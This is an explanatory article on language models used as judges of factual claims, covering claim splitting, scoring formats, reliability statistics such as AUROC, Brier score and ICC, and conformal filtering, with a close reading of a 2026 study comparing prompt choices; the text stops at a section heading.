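# Language Models as Judges of Factual Claims: Numeric and Boolean Scores, Reasoning, Evidence and Repeated Sampling

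## What does a language model do when it scores a factual claim?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluent text that mixes correct and incorrect statements. Checking that text by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers and companies often use another language model to do it. They show the model a statement, ask whether it is true or whether a given document supports it, and treat the reply as a score. Researchers call a model in this role a judge, a grader or an autorater.

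A claim is one short statement that can be true or false by itself, usually taken from a longer answer. The reference text is the document used to check the claim. A scorer is a language model together with its prompt (the instructions and material it receives) and the rule for turning its output into a score. The same model with a different prompt is a different scorer and can give the same claim a different score.

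### From a biography to a list of scores

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for much later work. The researchers prompted three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, then measured what share of the statements Wikipedia supported. One sentence in a biography of the performer Ylona Garcia listed three television appearances: *ASAP*, *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* and *Maalaala Mo Kaya*.

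That sentence is hard to judge as a whole because only part of it is right. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims in this way. So they had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, split each sentence into "atomic facts", which human annotators then revised. The Garcia sentence became eight claims, including that she appeared in ASAP, that ASAP is a TV show, and that she appeared in Maalaala Mo Kaya. Human checkers found support in Wikipedia for four of the claims. They found none for her appearances in two of the programmes, and they marked the claims that those two programmes are TV shows as irrelevant.

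The score of an answer y is the fraction of its claims that the knowledge source C supports:

f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every claim a in the list A.

Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so the Garcia sentence scores 4/8. The average score across all the biographies that ChatGPT did not decline to write was 58.3%.

The checking was automated because human checking cost about $4 per biography. For each claim, a program retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, places them before the claim, adds "True or False?" and sends everything to a model. If the model's probabilities are available, the program compares the probability of "True" with that of "False". ChatGPT did not provide these probabilities, so the program looked for "True" or "False" in its reply.

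The arithmetic assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim weighs the same, and that the source does not conflict with itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps these assumptions. The first does not always hold. Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of the disagreements between two annotators to claims that were open to debate. One such claim was that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article calls him one, but Alexander Graham Bell had built a metal detector decades before Fischer patented his.

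Later pipelines keep the same basic structure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, instruct their splitting model to avoid pronouns, because the scorer receives each claim alone, without the context needed to identify "he". The scorer then gives each claim a number, a program drops the claims with low numbers, and another prompt merges the rest into a paragraph. *RankJudge* (2026) uses a single prompt both to extract the claims and to mark each one as grounded or not.

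### Supported, true and remembered

A language model that scores a factual claim may be judging whether the claim is true or whether a given text supports it. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), the model receives a problem and an answer, with no document, and must reply True or False, so it can use only what it learned in training. That learning can still affect the score when a text is supplied. Min and colleagues describe the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, which their models accepted even with retrieved passages in the prompt, apparently because of his name. Another passage describes him as a Canadian architect.

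A scorer that judges claims only against a given text still needs a way to score claims the text doesn't mention. Chen and colleagues illustrate their true/false prompt with a short passage about Michael Scott, a character in the sitcom *The Office*. The passage describes him as regional manager of a branch of the paper company Dunder Mifflin. The claim that he is the CEO of Dunder Mifflin gets "false" because the passage contradicts it. The claim that he founded The Michael Scott Paper Company also gets "false", because the passage mentions no such company. In the series he does found it, so the claim is true but unsupported by the passage, and the label "false" doesn't distinguish unsupported claims from untrue ones.

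Min and colleagues took 30 claims that Wikipedia did not support from ChatGPT's biographies of obscure people and searched the wider web for evidence. They found support for three, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere. One in ten is only a rough guide, because the sample is small and Wikipedia covers obscure people least thoroughly. A narrower reference text, such as a single company report, would presumably omit far more true claims.

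Some judges have a separate label for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. The judge in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of answers about supplied documents, labels sentences as supported, unsupported or contradictory, with a fourth label for those that need no source, such as "Enjoy your fruit!". *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of fact-checking with language models, describes a similar division into supported, refuted and inconclusive, and criticises correct-or-incorrect metrics for missing subtler inaccuracies.

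There is no agreed rule for scoring a claim that the source doesn't mention. The prompt in *RankJudge* includes an instruction to skip most negative claims, on the ground that absence can't be verified for a single claim. The annotators in Min and colleagues' study treated absence as evidence. They rejected the claim that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra* because neither her page nor the film's page mentions the other. That seems fair when the source is an encyclopedia entry, but it would be reckless when the source is a two-page memo.

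### How the verdict comes out of the model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary and converts those numbers into probabilities. If z is the number for a token and T is a setting called temperature, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), summed over all tokens j.

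Suppose that after "True or False?" the token True has a logit of 2, False has a logit of 0, and all other tokens have negligible probability. At temperature T = 1, the probability of True is 0.88. It falls to 0.73 at T = 2 and rises to 0.98 at T = 0.5. The distribution gets flatter as the temperature rises. Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random.

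Greedy decoding would print True for this claim and discard the remaining 12%. Sampling at T = 1 would print True about 88 times in 100. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, but only repeated sampling shows the doubt in the printed answers. A program can read the probability directly only if the provider exposes it. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn that the probability-based methods in *UQLM*, their software package for detecting made-up answers, fail with interfaces that withhold these values, whereas a judge that writes its verdict works with any chat model.

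Repeated grading at a high temperature can also reveal unclear grading instructions. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, with a model as grader. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) graded each answer ten times at T = 2.0 and then read the answers whose grades varied most. One question asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The official answer was 200, and a model had answered 180. The grades varied because the instructions didn't make clear how close an answer had to be, so the researchers added an acceptable range to each numeric answer.

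When a model writes "0.8" as a score, it generates likely tokens, just as it does when it writes a date. This process doesn't ensure that the model gives the token True an 80% probability, let alone that it is right 80% of the time.

Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so reasoning can affect a verdict that comes after it. In prompted chain-of-thought, the user instructs the model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *The Future of Facts* uses this order, while *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* puts the label before the rationale, so the rationale cannot influence the label.

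Reasoning models work through a problem at length before replying, even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. Developers train them to do this, typically by rewarding correct final answers, and the reasoning often appears in a separate stretch of text that the user may never see. A model may therefore have reasoned before answering even if the prompt permits only a one-letter reply. Some models allow built-in reasoning to be switched off, and Chen and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models, an open family from Alibaba, both with and without it.

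### The verdicts that current graders return

Recent benchmarks mostly have the judge choose from a few named categories. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a Google suite of four factuality tests, uses several formats. *Cortex* (2026) has one of the shortest prompts for *SimpleQA*-style grading, ending in "Return only A, B, or C." The judge in *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, returns only a rating of how far the context supports a statement. Several of these graders compare a short answer with an official one, which is easier than checking a claim against a long document, so their formats may not suit that task.

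| Grader | What it judges | Permitted verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, Parametric | Short answer against the official answer | Correct, incorrect, not attempted, unknown; three grades averaged |
| Cheng and colleagues, Search | Short answer against the official answer | Correct, incorrect, not attempted |
| Cheng and colleagues, Grounding v2 | Whole response against a document | Accurate or not accurate; two judges averaged |
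| Cheng and colleagues, Multimodal | Answer about an image against a list of facts | Two Boolean verdicts: essential facts covered, no contradiction |
| Haas and colleagues | Short answer against the official answer | Correct, incorrect, not attempted |
| *CanLegalRAGBench* | Statement against supplied context | 0, 1 or 2 |
| *RankJudge* | Each claim against a reference text | Grounded: true or false |

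The Parametric grader can use the label "unknown" when it cannot determine whether two answers match, and Cheng and colleagues report that adding this label improved the grading. To test the effect of a prompt's wording, they also compared the old Grounding prompt with a slightly modified one on 320 responses with human ratings. The more informative measure here is the F1 score for ungrounded responses, which combines the share of them that the judge flagged with the share of its flags that were correct. With GPT-5 as judge, the new wording raised this score from 36.2 to 50.3 but lowered overall accuracy from 79.1% to 71.6%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it lowered the F1 score from 40.0 to 15.9. These were verdicts on whole responses, but there is no obvious reason why verdicts on single claims would be unaffected by wording.

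### What the scores are for

A benchmark needs an accurate overall score, so errors on single claims do little harm if wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections cancel out. A scorer that judges single claims better can still give a less accurate overall score. Min and colleagues found this with InstructGPT's biographies. ChatGPT with retrieved passages detected unsupported claims better than a system built on a small LLaMA model, with an F1 of 87.5 against 83.2. But ChatGPT's mistakes were mostly wrongful acceptances, so its estimate of the overall score differed from the human figure by 5.1 points, compared with 1.4 points for the LLaMA system.

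Cancellation doesn't help with filtering, because filtering works on single claims. To remove doubtful claims from an answer before a user sees it, true claims must score above false ones, with a threshold between them. Chen and colleagues set the threshold by conformal filtering, which uses labelled examples to meet a target error rate. If a true claim and a false claim receive the same score, no threshold can separate them.

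Training is the most demanding use of a scorer, because the model being trained adapts to whatever the scorer rewards. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) re-ran five training methods meant to improve factuality. One of them, FactGRPO, includes the reward S/(1 + T), where T here is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that the evidence supports. If 80% of claims are supported, an answer of 10 claims earns 8/11, or 0.73, and an answer of 40 claims earns 32/41, or 0.78, so adding claims raises the reward slightly even when the supported share stays the same. Supported claims also count when they don't help answer the question, and 36% of the trained model's biographies contained such claims. Both problems would remain even if the scorer judged every claim correctly.

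### One claim under two prompts

A terse prompt in the style of 2023 consists of a passage, a claim and the question "True or False?". If the claim is that Michael Scott founded The Michael Scott Paper Company, and the passage never mentions it, the model replies only "False" and the program records 0.

Chen and colleagues' detailed scoring prompt produces a longer reply, because the model must copy out the parts of the passage that bear on its decision and write its reasoning before giving a score between 0.0 and 1.0. The model would probably quote the line about Dunder Mifflin, note that the passage mentions no other company, and give a low score. Over five runs, it might return 0.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.2 (invented figures), which average 0.1. The prompt defines 0.0 as false, contradicted or poorly supported and 1.0 as factual and well supported. It doesn't define 0.5, so the model has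 to infer what scores in the middle mean.

The two versions differ in four choices: whether the model gives a number or a Boolean verdict, whether it reasons first, whether it quotes evidence, and whether it is called once or several times. These choices are independent, so one model and one passage allow sixteen possible scorers. The scorers also differ in how much text the model must generate. ChatGPT's biographies in 2023 contained about 35 claims each, so making five calls per claim takes about 175 calls per biography, each producing a paragraph, while the terse prompt takes about 35 calls, each producing a single word.

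## What would make such a score reliable?

People who call a score reliable may mean any of four things. Discrimination means that true claims tend to score higher than false ones. Calibration means that scores match the share of claims that are true, so about 80% of claims scored 0.8 are true. Stability means that the scorer gives the same claim the same score each time. Resolution means that the scores take enough different values to let a user choose a cutoff. A scorer can do well on one of these and badly on another, so each needs its own measure.

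### A measure for each property

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick one true claim and one false claim at random. AUROC is the chance that the true one scores higher, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻),

where s⁺ is the score of the true claim and s⁻ the score of the false one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three true claims score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two false claims score 0.8 and 0.3. Of the six possible pairs, the true claim wins four, ties one and loses one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Real figures are often in this region. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), a comparison of methods for spotting made-up claims in long answers, the best method reached between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the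 model and the dataset. The labels there came from FActScore grades, so they contain some errors of their own.

For calibration, a common choice is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the score and the truth:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (s(i) − y(i))², summed over N claims,

where y(i) is 1 if claim i is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. The five claims above give 0.188, and a scorer that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. The Brier score also rewards discrimination, so it doesn't isolate calibration. Expected calibration error comes closer: it groups claims with similar scores and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its share of true claims.

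Test-retest agreement, the simplest measure of stability, is the share of claims that get the same verdict on two runs. It flatters a scorer that gives nearly everything the same verdict. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − D(o)/D(e),

where D(o) is the disagreement between runs on the same claim, and D(e) is the disagreement that would remain if someone shuffled all the verdicts among the claims. Suppose a scorer judges 100 claims twice and 94 of the verdicts match. If half of all its verdicts are "true", α is 0.88. If 95% of them are "true", shuffled verdicts would match about 90% of the time anyway, and α is only 0.37.

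For numeric scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between claims and not from rerunning the scorer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, give a formula for different raters that works equally well for repeated runs. For n claims and k runs,

ICC = (M(c) − M(e)) / (M(c) + (k − 1)M(e) + (k/n)(M(r) − M(e))),

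where M(c), M(r) and M(e) are the mean squares (average squared deviations) for claims, for runs and for the leftover noise. This version describes a single run. A second version describes the average of all k runs and normally comes out higher, so an ICC means little until the reader knows which version it is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites a convention that values below 0.60 are "poor to moderate".

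The ICC also depends on how much scores vary between claims. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 between claims, and rerunning adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ICC is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 0.9. If the standard deviation between claims is only 0.1, the same scorer's ICC falls to 0.5, although the noise is the same. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a more extreme case with an older reliability statistic, KR-20, which was 0.52 for a judge's verdicts and would have been the same for a scorer that made no errors.

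Resolution can be a plain count of distinct scores, but a count treats a value that the scorer used once like a value it used a thousand times. The effective number of levels allows for this:

D = 1 / Σ p(v)², summed over every score value v,

where p(v) is the share of claims with that score. The sum is the chance that two randomly drawn claims tie. The five claims above use four values, but two of them share a score, so D is 3.6. In Gondara, Novikova and colleagues' *The Format is the Filter* (2026), three judges rated the quality of responses from 0 to 100. They used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and D was between 7.0 and 9.9.

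### How the properties come apart

Invented scorers make the differences easy to see. The ones below score 100 claims, of which 60 are true.

| Scorer | AUROC | Brier score | Identical on a rerun | Distinct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 ("true") | 0.5 | 0.400 | 100% | 1 |
| Always 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.240 | 100% | 1 |
| Random, in steps of 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.335 | 1% | about 64 |
| 0.55 if true, 0.45 if false | 1 | 0.203 | 100% | 2 |
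| 1 if true, 0 if false | 1 | 0 | 100% | 2 |

The scorer that always returns "true" is perfectly stable but can't tell true claims from false ones. Its alpha is undefined because shuffling identical verdicts produces no disagreement to compare with. The scorer that always returns 0.6 is just as stable and also perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the claims are true, but it can't tell them apart either. The random scorer has the best resolution in the table.

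The last two rows differ only in calibration. Replacing 0.55 with 1 and 0.45 with 0 lowers the Brier score from 0.203 to 0 without changing the order of the claims. Any rescaling that always maps a higher score to a higher score leaves AUROC unchanged. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) uses this property to compare safety scores from judges that differ in severity. Rescaling is therefore a simple way to correct scores that are systematically too high, but it can't fix the ranking when a false claim scores higher than a true one. It also can't add resolution. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) point out in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* that a score with four values still offers four thresholds after recalibration.

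Sun and colleagues asked nine models yes/no questions from three datasets and had them state their confidence. Ranking the cases by confidence scored 0.80 on average, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. But the median model-dataset pair had only six levels at which to set a threshold, and the median share of cases at the most common level was 58%. The count of levels treats 0.1 and 0.9 as one because the system accepts a confident "no" as readily as a confident "yes", so a filter that keeps only high-scoring claims might have a few more levels.

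A judge that separates correct from incorrect answers well can still give scores that depend heavily on the scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models grade answers to hard science and mathematics questions on a scale from 0 to 5, and then on an odd one from 0.74 to 1.48. Google's small Gemma-3-4B had an AUROC of 0.875, against 0.841 for Qwen3-8B. But when both sets of scores were converted to a 100-point scale, 88% of Gemma's scores differed by more than 10 points between the two versions, compared with 16% of Qwen's. A threshold chosen for Gemma on one scale would therefore be nearly useless on the other, even after conversion.

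### A stable scorer can be stably wrong

Stability is an appealing measure because it needs no labels, only repeated runs of the scorer on the same claim. But a stable score can still be wrong, because a model that has learned something false will usually repeat it, and a low temperature makes its answers vary even less.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested this with 21 models from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. The models chose the better of two responses to the same prompt rather than scoring claims. The pairs came from three benchmarks: MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons by human experts), JudgeBench (350 pairs with an objectively correct answer) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response). The researchers set the temperature to 0 and suppressed built-in reasoning where they could. For 17 of the models, they repeated the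 MT-Bench and JudgeBench comparisons three to five times and computed alpha across the repeats.

On JudgeBench, the closest of the three to fact-checking, the most repeatable judges were Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with alphas of 0.979, 0.978 and 0.974. They were almost equally stable, but their agreement with the correct answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.289, 0.841 and 0.875. Kappa is (p(o) − p(e))/(1 − p(e)), where p(o) is the share of verdicts that match and p(e) is the share that would match by luck alone, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

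Qwen's judgments were steady partly because it preferred one position. Norman and colleagues showed each MT-Bench pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first response half the time. Qwen's rate was 19 percentage points away from 50%. A scorer that reads one claim at a time can't have this bias, but it presumably can have other fixed habits, such as accepting whatever sounds familiar, and these would raise test-retest agreement in the same way.

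In the study's other headline result, the best judge on MT-Bench matched 84.9% of the human choices but had a kappa of only 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance alone can't explain it, because 84.9% agreement on three equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.77. The percentage leaves out every pair that the humans called a tie, and kappa probably includes them. The safer conclusion is that results on one benchmark don't transfer to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

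*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) examines numeric scores from two small judge models that run on a local computer. GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, wrote 300 responses to 100 questions. Nine people rated each response from 0 to 100, and each judge model scored it three times with the same instructions.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
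| Correlation with human ratings | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from human ratings | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |
| Correlation on factual questions only | 0.592 | 0.678 |

The more repeatable judge did worse on all four comparisons with people in the table, although its scores correlated better with human ratings on instruction following (0.462 against 0.154) and slightly better on writing. The 95% intervals for the two overall correlations overlap heavily, so that difference could be luck, but the intervals for the average distance are far apart. Much of LLaMA's distance comes from overscoring, so subtracting a constant would reduce it without changing the correlation. Two judges are too few to establish a trade-off between stability and accuracy, and nothing in Tiwari's data suggests one. The data do show that a judge can have 97%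 repeat agreement and still have a correlation with human ratings below 0.3.

The evidence closest to factual claims comes from Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026). *Beyond Verdicts* tested models on 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresents a real study. Models received each claim with the full study three times at a temperature of 0.1. With a detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 returned the same verdict in all three runs on every claim, and it rejected 45% of them. GPT-5 was consistent on only 73% of the claims but rejected 75% on average. Because every claim was false, a scorer that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100%, so these figures measure only how often a model rejects false claims, not how well it distinguishes them from true ones.

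Agreement between different models does not prove that their scores are valid. Li and colleagues had six models and twelve graduate students rate 25 items on a scale from 0 to 5. The items came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for the models' average was 0.82, but the ICC between that average and the human average was 0.57. A model that scores consistently across runs may also disagree with other models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 rated responses for signs of misalignment and gave 94% of them identical scores across three runs (ICC 0.977), but alpha between its scores and a second judge's was only 0.627.

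Instability does limit validity. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with any outside quantity can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so an ICC of 0.5 caps the correlation at about 0.71. This supports the order of checks in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which tests a judge's consistency first and compares the judge with humans only if it passes. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't replace the consistency check. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a pilot in which Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of responses ten times at temperature 0 and gave the same verdict all ten times on only 80% of the pairs.

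### Which property matters for which use

A benchmark's average score can be reliable even when individual judgements vary considerably between runs. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning an unchanged judge altered 21.2% of the outcomes on single prompts but moved the overall score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, while switching to a different judge moved it by up to four points. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated its model-graded metrics ten times on 200 instances per task. The 95% interval for average factual correctness was 0.009 wide, though intervals of this size are comparable to the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking. The average is not reliable if the judge consistently leans towards acceptance or rejection.

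Filtering depends mainly on discrimination, and then on resolution. Calibration matters less if labelled examples set the threshold, as in conformal filtering, because the procedure uses only the order of the scores. AUROC is an imperfect guide to filtering performance because it averages over all pairs of claims, while a strict filter's errors come from the few false claims that score near the top. Sun and colleagues therefore also report how many cases a system can accept while keeping errors below 5%.

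Calibration is essential when people take the score at face value, for example when an interface shows readers "90% likely to be true", or when a company sets a cut-off of 0.9 without labelled data to check it. Stability for each claim matters most when a single verdict has consequences. For example, an author could fairly object if the same sentence failed a check on Monday and passed on Tuesday, even if the judge had a high AUROC.

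Training probably tolerates noise more and bias less than a benchmark does, but the difference is only one of degree. Random errors in the reward tend to average out over many updates, though they slow learning. A consistent error rewards the same kind of falsehood every time, so the model can learn to produce it.

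## What happened when the prompting choices were tested together?

Chen and colleagues' March 2026 study is the most direct test of the four choices, because it varied them all at once and its scorers judged factual claims rather than whole responses. They tested all sixteen combinations of output format, reasoning, quotation and repetition (one or five scorer calls per claim) on each model.

Testing every combination of the choices gives each comparison eight matched pairs. For example, numeric output is compared with Boolean output with and without reasoning, with and without quotation, and with one call and with five. A study that tried reasoning only with numeric output would miss an effect that appears only with Boolean output.

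The claims came from answers to three sets of questions: FActScore's requests for biographies, 1,050 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH, and 1,000 queries from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. The scorer always had a reference text. Mathematics problems have no source document, so a model wrote a reference text for each problem, with the definitions, theorems and formulas needed but not the solution. A scorer on MATH has to do the calculation itself, so those results are a weaker guide to checking claims against a document.

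The fullest prompt asks for quotation, reasoning and a score, and also tells the model to give 1.0 to any claim that follows logically from the reference text, even if the text doesn't state it.

Chen and colleagues compared the scorers by what was left of the answers after conformal filtering:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Power | Share of true claims that survive |
| False positive rate | Share of false claims that survive |
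| Non-empty rate | Share of answers with at least one surviving claim |
| Empirical factuality | Share of answers with no false claim left, counting empty answers as successes |
| Non-vacuous empirical factuality | The same share among non-empty answers |
| Sufficient correctness | Share of answers that still contain enough correct information to answer the query |

All six depend on the filter as well as on the scorer, so it matters how the filter works.

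### How conformal filtering sets its threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced the method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. They had GPT-4 answer questions, split its answers into claims, and merge the claims that passed the filter. They labelled 50 answers from each of three datasets by hand because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels. On biographies, filtering kept roughly half the claims and raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%.

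The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate answers to n calibration queries, split them into claims, score every claim, and label every claim true or false.
2. For each query, find the highest score of any false claim. This is the query's candidate threshold, because keeping only the claims that score above it leaves no false ones. A query without false claims gets a candidate of minus infinity.
3. Sort the candidates from lowest to highest and take number k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where α is the target error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
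4. In new answers, delete every claim that doesn't score above the threshold.

With 100 calibration queries and a 10% error target, k is 91 (101 × 0.9 = 90.9, rounded up), so the threshold is the 91st smallest candidate. The filter therefore allows nine calibration queries to have false claims above the threshold.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If a new query resembles the calibration queries, its candidate is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions in the combined list. It therefore has a 91/101 chance, or 90.1%, of falling among the lowest 91, in which case the filtered answer contains no false claim. This resemblance is called exchangeability, and it means that the order in which the queries arrived carries no information. The argument also requires correct labels and no tied candidates.

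This guarantee holds on average over queries, so it can fail badly for one topic. It also covers whole answers, so one false claim among thirty makes an answer a failure, while an empty answer counts as a success.

Empty answers can make a filter look much better than it is. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) filtered GPT-4o-mini's answers to Natural Questions at a 95% target. By the official measure, 96.4% of the filtered answers were free of unsupported claims. But only 9.7% of the answers had any claims left, and only 71.7% of those were fully supported.

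The filter still removes every claim from many answers when the generator is newer. In Rehman and Yeh's *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), 17% of GPT-6 Luna's answers on Natural Questions, 36% on HotpotQA and 51% on TriviaQA kept at least one claim at the 95% target. Both studies scored claims by text similarity, so their results measure how much the filter removes, not how well any prompt works. They also used only 30 calibration queries at a time. At a 95% target, k is then 30, so the highest-scoring unsupported claim in the calibration set determines the threshold.

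### What the filter does to Boolean scores

With Boolean scores, a query's candidate is 1 if the scorer marked any of the query's false claims true, 0 if it marked all of them false, and minus infinity if the query had no false claims.

Suppose ten of the 100 calibration queries contain a false claim marked true. Their candidates are the ten largest, so the 91st smallest is 1. No claim can score above 1, so the filter removes every claim from every answer. If only nine queries contain such a claim, the 91st smallest candidate is 0 or lower, and the filter keeps every claim marked true. Misjudging one more claim, out of perhaps two thousand, can therefore empty every answer.

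A numeric scorer that makes the same ten mistakes may perform better. If it gives the ten false claims scores between 0.7 and 1.0, the threshold is 0.7, and true claims with scores of 0.8 or 0.9 still pass. But if it gives all ten a score of 1.0, it fails in the same way as the Boolean scorer. This could plausibly happen, because numeric scores from language models bunch together. In Sun and colleagues' data, the most common confidence level typically covered more than half the cases.

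Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem assumes that no two candidates are equal, so they added a little random noise to the scores to break ties. Rehman and Yeh also added a small perturbation. Noise changes the Boolean result a great deal. If m of the 100 queries each contain one false claim marked true, and m is at least nine, the filter with random tie-breaking keeps on average 10/(m + 1) of the claims marked true.

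| Queries with a false claim marked true | Claims marked true that survive, no tie-breaking | With random tie-breaking (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 91% |
| 20 | 0% | 48% |
| 40 | 0% | 24% |

Keeping claims that equal the threshold, as well as those above it, would not solve the problem either. With twenty such queries, that rule would keep every claim marked true, and about 20% of answers would contain a false claim, twice the target.

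The filter's contribution to any advantage of numeric scores therefore depends on how it treats ties. Without tie-breaking, one extra mistake can make a Boolean scorer lose all its accepted claims, so a comparison after filtering is weak evidence of which format better separates true claims from false ones. With tie-breaking, the filter deletes accepted claims at random when the scores are Boolean, but can delete the least certain ones when the scores are numeric. Any numeric advantage that remains with tie-breaking would reflect real information in the scores.

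To separate the two explanations, one could round the numeric scores to 0 or 1, filter again, and measure how much of the advantage disappears. If the rounded scores do as badly as Boolean ones, the model judges claims equally well in both formats, and numeric scores help because they have more levels.

### Which choices helped

None of the sixteen combinations was best in every condition. Chen and colleagues found that numeric output reliably beat Boolean output and that sampling several responses improved results throughout. Whether reasoning or quotation helped depended on the model and the target. Their full plots cover four models at five targets from 75% to 95%, for both FActScore and MATH.

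The numeric advantage was larger on MATH. Chen and colleagues suggest that a number better captures degrees of certainty in a multi-step derivation. The filter could also explain the difference. If scorers accept more false claims in mathematics, more calibration queries will contain a false claim marked true, and that situation degrades Boolean scores most. The plots aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

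They also don't give the size of any effect. Chen and colleagues present the results as radar charts that draw each scorer as a polygon with one corner per measure. A reader can see that one polygon usually lies outside another, but not whether switching to numbers typically saves two or twenty more true claims in every hundred. The five targets presumably apply different thresholds to the same scores, so agreement across them is weaker evidence than agreement across five separate experiments.

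The inconsistent results for reasoning and quotation may mean that they help some models and harm others, which would matter to anyone choosing a prompt for a particular model. They are hard to justify as a default on this evidence, though, because they account for most of the text that the scorer generates.

Chen and colleagues call repeated sampling "consistency averaging" but explain it in parentheses as a majority of several responses, so it is unclear which they used. The two methods differ for Boolean scores. If four of five calls return "true", the average is 0.8, but the majority verdict is 1. Averaging five Boolean verdicts reduces noise and also gives the filter more thresholds, because it allows six score levels where a majority vote allows only two. If Chen and colleagues averaged, repetition may have helped Boolean scorers partly by giving them finer scores, which numeric output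 provides directly.

### How good were the labels?

OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano labelled the claims, most of which nobody checked by hand. It used a Boolean prompt with quotation and reasoning, and was instructed to answer "false" when a case was ambiguous. To test the labels, Chen and colleagues had two graduate students independently label 200 FActScore claims. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77%, while the students agreed with each other on 73%.

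Chen and colleagues conclude that gpt-5-nano performs on a par with individual human annotators. Their sample of 200 claims supports this but is too small to show that the model is better, because each percentage has a margin of error of about six points. Matching the students is also a modest achievement, since they disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of the claims. If the model and both students made mistakes independently, and equally often in both directions, the agreement rates would imply error rates of about 11% for the model and 16% for each student. The true error rates could be quite different, because people and models may misjudge the same unclear claims.

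Conformal filtering is very sensitive to such errors. Suppose a perfect scorer gives 1 to every true claim, each answer contains 20 true claims, and the labeller wrongly rejects 1% of true claims. Then about 18% of the calibration queries (1 − 0.99²⁰) will contain a top-scoring claim labelled false. At the 90% target, the filter allows only nine such queries in 100, so without tie-breaking it would remove every claim from every answer.

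Label errors therefore reduce power for every prompt, but probably most for scorers that give many claims the top score, as a Boolean scorer does with every claim it accepts. Some of the advantage of numeric scores could come from the way label errors interact with tied scores, even if the numbers contained little extra information about the truth.

The guarantee also depends on gpt-5-nano's labels. A 90% target means that 90% of answers contain no claim that gpt-5-nano would reject, and the share with no errors may differ.

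### Larger scorers were not reliably better

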